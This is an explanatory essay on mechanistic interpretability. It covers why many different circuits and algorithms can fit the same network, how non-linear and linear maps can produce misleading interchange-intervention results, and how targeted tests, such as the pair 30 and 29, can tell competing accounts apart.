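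The team searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuit if it still got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label its neurons with logical operations such as AND and OR. In the algorithm-first search, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that held its intermediate results. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention had the predicted effect.

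In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed. They had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in all. The team tried only two formulas on this network, and both fitted, in a total of 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

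These totals overstate how many different methods the networks might be using. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every result of the algorithm-first search. Four of the 56 formulas fitted, in a total of twelve placements. In all twelve, the same neuron registers whether both inputs are 1, and other neurons register whether at least one is. Two of the formulas are the same calculation with the labels reversed ("both" and "not both"), and the other two add a redundant step.

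Some of the labellings also differ only where the circuit-first search did not test. Two labellings of one circuit are identical except at the output neuron, where they differ on a combination of values that no input produces. An experimenter could create that combination by swapping activity from two inputs, and the result would count against at least one labelling. So part of the problem is that researchers stop testing too early. The rest is harder to fix, because if either of two neurons can do a job, no experiment will show that only one of them is the real circuit.

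Language models have the same redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested every subset of selected groups of neurons, found alternative circuits less common when the model was confident and more common when it was unsure. One might expect the opposite, because a large model has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same output, and a small difference does not change an answer that leads by a clear margin.

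The 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name-retrieval circuit should therefore be read as one sufficient list, possibly among several. The evidence for what particular heads do doesn't depend on the list being unique.

### A map that does the network's work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole neurons. Researchers who study larger networks usually search for variables spread over many neurons, so they first need a map that turns the activity into new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

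- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition matters most. If every input produces its own pattern of activity, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's variable, and present the result as a coordinate. When an experimenter swaps that coordinate, the map can select a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so the swap succeeds even though the map calculated the variable rather than the network.

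The proof does not apply where a network discards information. For example, the first layer of the hand-built pair-comparing network discards the number of 1s, so no map can recover it. Attention-free networks that add two embeddings have identical activity for 10 + 3 and 3 + 10, so no map can show that they still hold the first number separately. Showing that a network has lost information an algorithm needs is therefore one of the few ways to rule out that algorithm under any map.

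In experiments on small networks trained on the pair-comparing task, linear maps located the two comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, nearly every swap worked in every layer. The most complex map succeeded on more than 80% of swaps even in a network with random weights.

The team then studied name retrieval in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one variable recording whether the two names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. In the largest model, a non-linear map with eight layers made nearly every swap succeed throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Such maps also fitted the two smallest models, which never learned it. These models break the theorem's fifth condition, so in practice the problem also occurs where the proof doesn't apply.

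But an algorithm that simply stored the first object in the pair-comparing task was hard to fit, succeeding on only about half the swaps with every kind of map. The team's further experiments suggest that the non-linear map was too small. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so researchers may still fail to find it.

### Linear maps can mislead too

If a search that allows any map finds a variable, that doesn't show the variable is present in the network. Allowing only linear maps is meant to fix this, but linear maps can miss a real code, such as the onion code in small recurrent networks, so a failed linear search doesn't rule the variable out.

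A successful linear search can also be wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated pieces of information. Suppose a model's activity includes two numbers, g and v. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The model never uses g to choose the verb. For "The man next to the counter", both numbers are −1.

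A linear map can describe this state by g and the difference v − g, which is 0. If we swap in g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep the difference at 0, v has to become 1, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The link between g and v comes entirely from the map, even though the result looks as if the model makes verbs plural for women.

Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced this absurd result in Pythia-1b. They also found a more plausible but misleading result in Llama 3.1 8B, where they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a 1. Swapping that variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable by rotating the activity, but they did with a slightly more flexible linear map. Yet when they removed the two dimensions the map had identified, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared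 with 99.1% normally. They could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry never does.

The small drop isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal. Still, it shows why a swap and a removal are more informative together. Removing the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues linked to addition in the same model does badly hurt accuracy.

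### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can limit the map's complexity and run it on an untrained network as a control. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps succeeded more often as training went on, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the eight-layer map succeeded from the start. This makes the linear result more believable, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges that it has no formal argument for preferring linear maps. The linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model did, so even they may have learned part of the task.

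Testing on new inputs is a stricter check. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences that reused the training names, but failed when the sentences had entirely different names. A variable for the order of the names should not depend on which names they are, so this failure suggests that the maps had fit the training examples rather than captured a general feature of the model.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on prediction. They accept a permissive definition under which a network may implement many algorithms, but say that few of these explain much. If a child solves the pair-comparing task with shapes and faces, the hypothesis that the child compares pairs predicts success with up and down arrows too, while an elaborate map fitted only to those examples predicts nothing about arrows.

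Preferring shorter descriptions helps if the length includes both the algorithm and the map between it and the network. A one-line algorithm that needs an eight-layer network to translate it is not a short explanation. But this preference rarely leaves only one account. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they doubt that an entirely different account should be rejected because it uses one extra neuron.

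Requiring a guarantee is the most demanding restriction. The compact proofs for permutation networks used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy that holds for every input. Replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that the circuit remains stable when the examples change. Either kind of guarantee rules out some bad explanations, but two different explanations could meet the same guarantee.

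### Whether the mess is in the network or in the units

The messiness might come from the units that researchers chose rather than from the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows that the same model can look different depending on the unit. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were similar from one example to the next, but different tasks used largely the same parts. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

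Some measurements don't describe what the network computes. An attention head scores a position by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. If we double every query and halve every key, the scores stay the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that a quantity which changes under such a rewrite, such as the length of a key, describes only one way of writing the network down. They accept that the geometry of the particular weights training produced is also a fact, but say researchers must show that it recurs across training runs before claiming anything more general.

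This argument is weaker against counts of neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons together usually changes what the network computes. So neurons are not arbitrary units, even if they are not always the most useful ones.

A simple, general account of a network and a messy, detailed one can both be true. For example, OthelloGPT stores the state of the board, and many of its neurons apply narrow local rules. The dispute over whether modular addition networks use one algorithm or two is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include. Geiger and colleagues point out that having both levels of description is normal in computing, where a general method can have several detailed versions.

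The two descriptions are incompatible when they predict different errors. OthelloGPT could store the board and still make mistakes in working it out, but it could not make those mistakes if it applied the rules of Othello exactly. The neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 without checking whose discs were there is evidence against exact rule-following. The circuits that matched GPT-2 small's right answers but not its mistakes were also incomplete, whatever units were used to describe them.

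### Two accounts that part at 30 and 29

Two accounts of a network can pass the same tests. For example, a hypothetical network reads two different numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the larger. On the digit account, it compares the tens digits and looks at the units digits only if the tens are equal. On the voting account, it multiplies the difference between the tens digits by 5, adds the difference between the units digits, and picks the first number if the total is positive.

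| Numbers | Digit account | Voting account |
|---|---|---|
| 52 and 31 | 52 | 10 + 1 = 11, so 52 |
| 47 and 45 | 47 | 0 + 2 = 2, so 47 |
| 64 and 58 | 64 | 5 − 4 = 1, so 64 |
| 30 and 29 | 30 | 5 − 9 = −4, so 29 |

If researchers had tested only the first three pairs, they would have had no reason to prefer either account. A larger random test might not help, because the voting account gives a wrong answer for only 90 of the 4,950 possible pairs and a tie for another 45. A test of 30 random pairs would miss all of these more than 40% of the time. Someone who has written down both accounts can instead choose a pair on which they differ, such as 30 and 29.

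If the network answers 29, the digit account is wrong. If it answers 30, this voting account is wrong, but a version that multiplies the tens by 10 remains possible. That version gives the correct answer for every pair, so no list of answers can distinguish it from the digit account. An experimenter could instead halve the signal for the tens inside the network. The revised voting account predicts that the answer will change to 29, because 5 − 9 is negative. The digit account predicts no change, as long as the network can still identify the larger tens digit. The risk in this experiment is that the network may never produce a half-strength signal by itself.

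### Readability as a reason to choose

Readable explanations make good working hypotheses because people can see which results would contradict them. The three-step rule for names, for example, suggested testing prompts in which both names occur twice. A list of several thousand neurons and their weights might fit the model better but would not have suggested that test.

Geiger and colleagues add a reason to expect simple explanations to be right fairly often. People and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that fit short descriptions, so the principles that describe a task briefly may resemble those that a successful learner uses. A simple account also gives researchers a standard for identifying mistakes. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly, except that it treats one pair of unlike faces as alike. An exact account would include that exception in the algorithm, whereas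 the simpler account counts it as an error, which may be more useful to someone who wants to correct it.

Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer a single coherent explanation and find several incompatible ones unsatisfying. They also collected phrases from well-known papers, such as "discover the circuit", that imply there is only one. If thousands of explanations pass the same tests, a researcher who reports the most readable one has chosen it partly for reasons unrelated to the network.

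Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A readable account that is right 99% of the time may be enough. But it is a poor guide to when the network will fail, because the exceptions left out to keep it readable may be the cases where the network fails.
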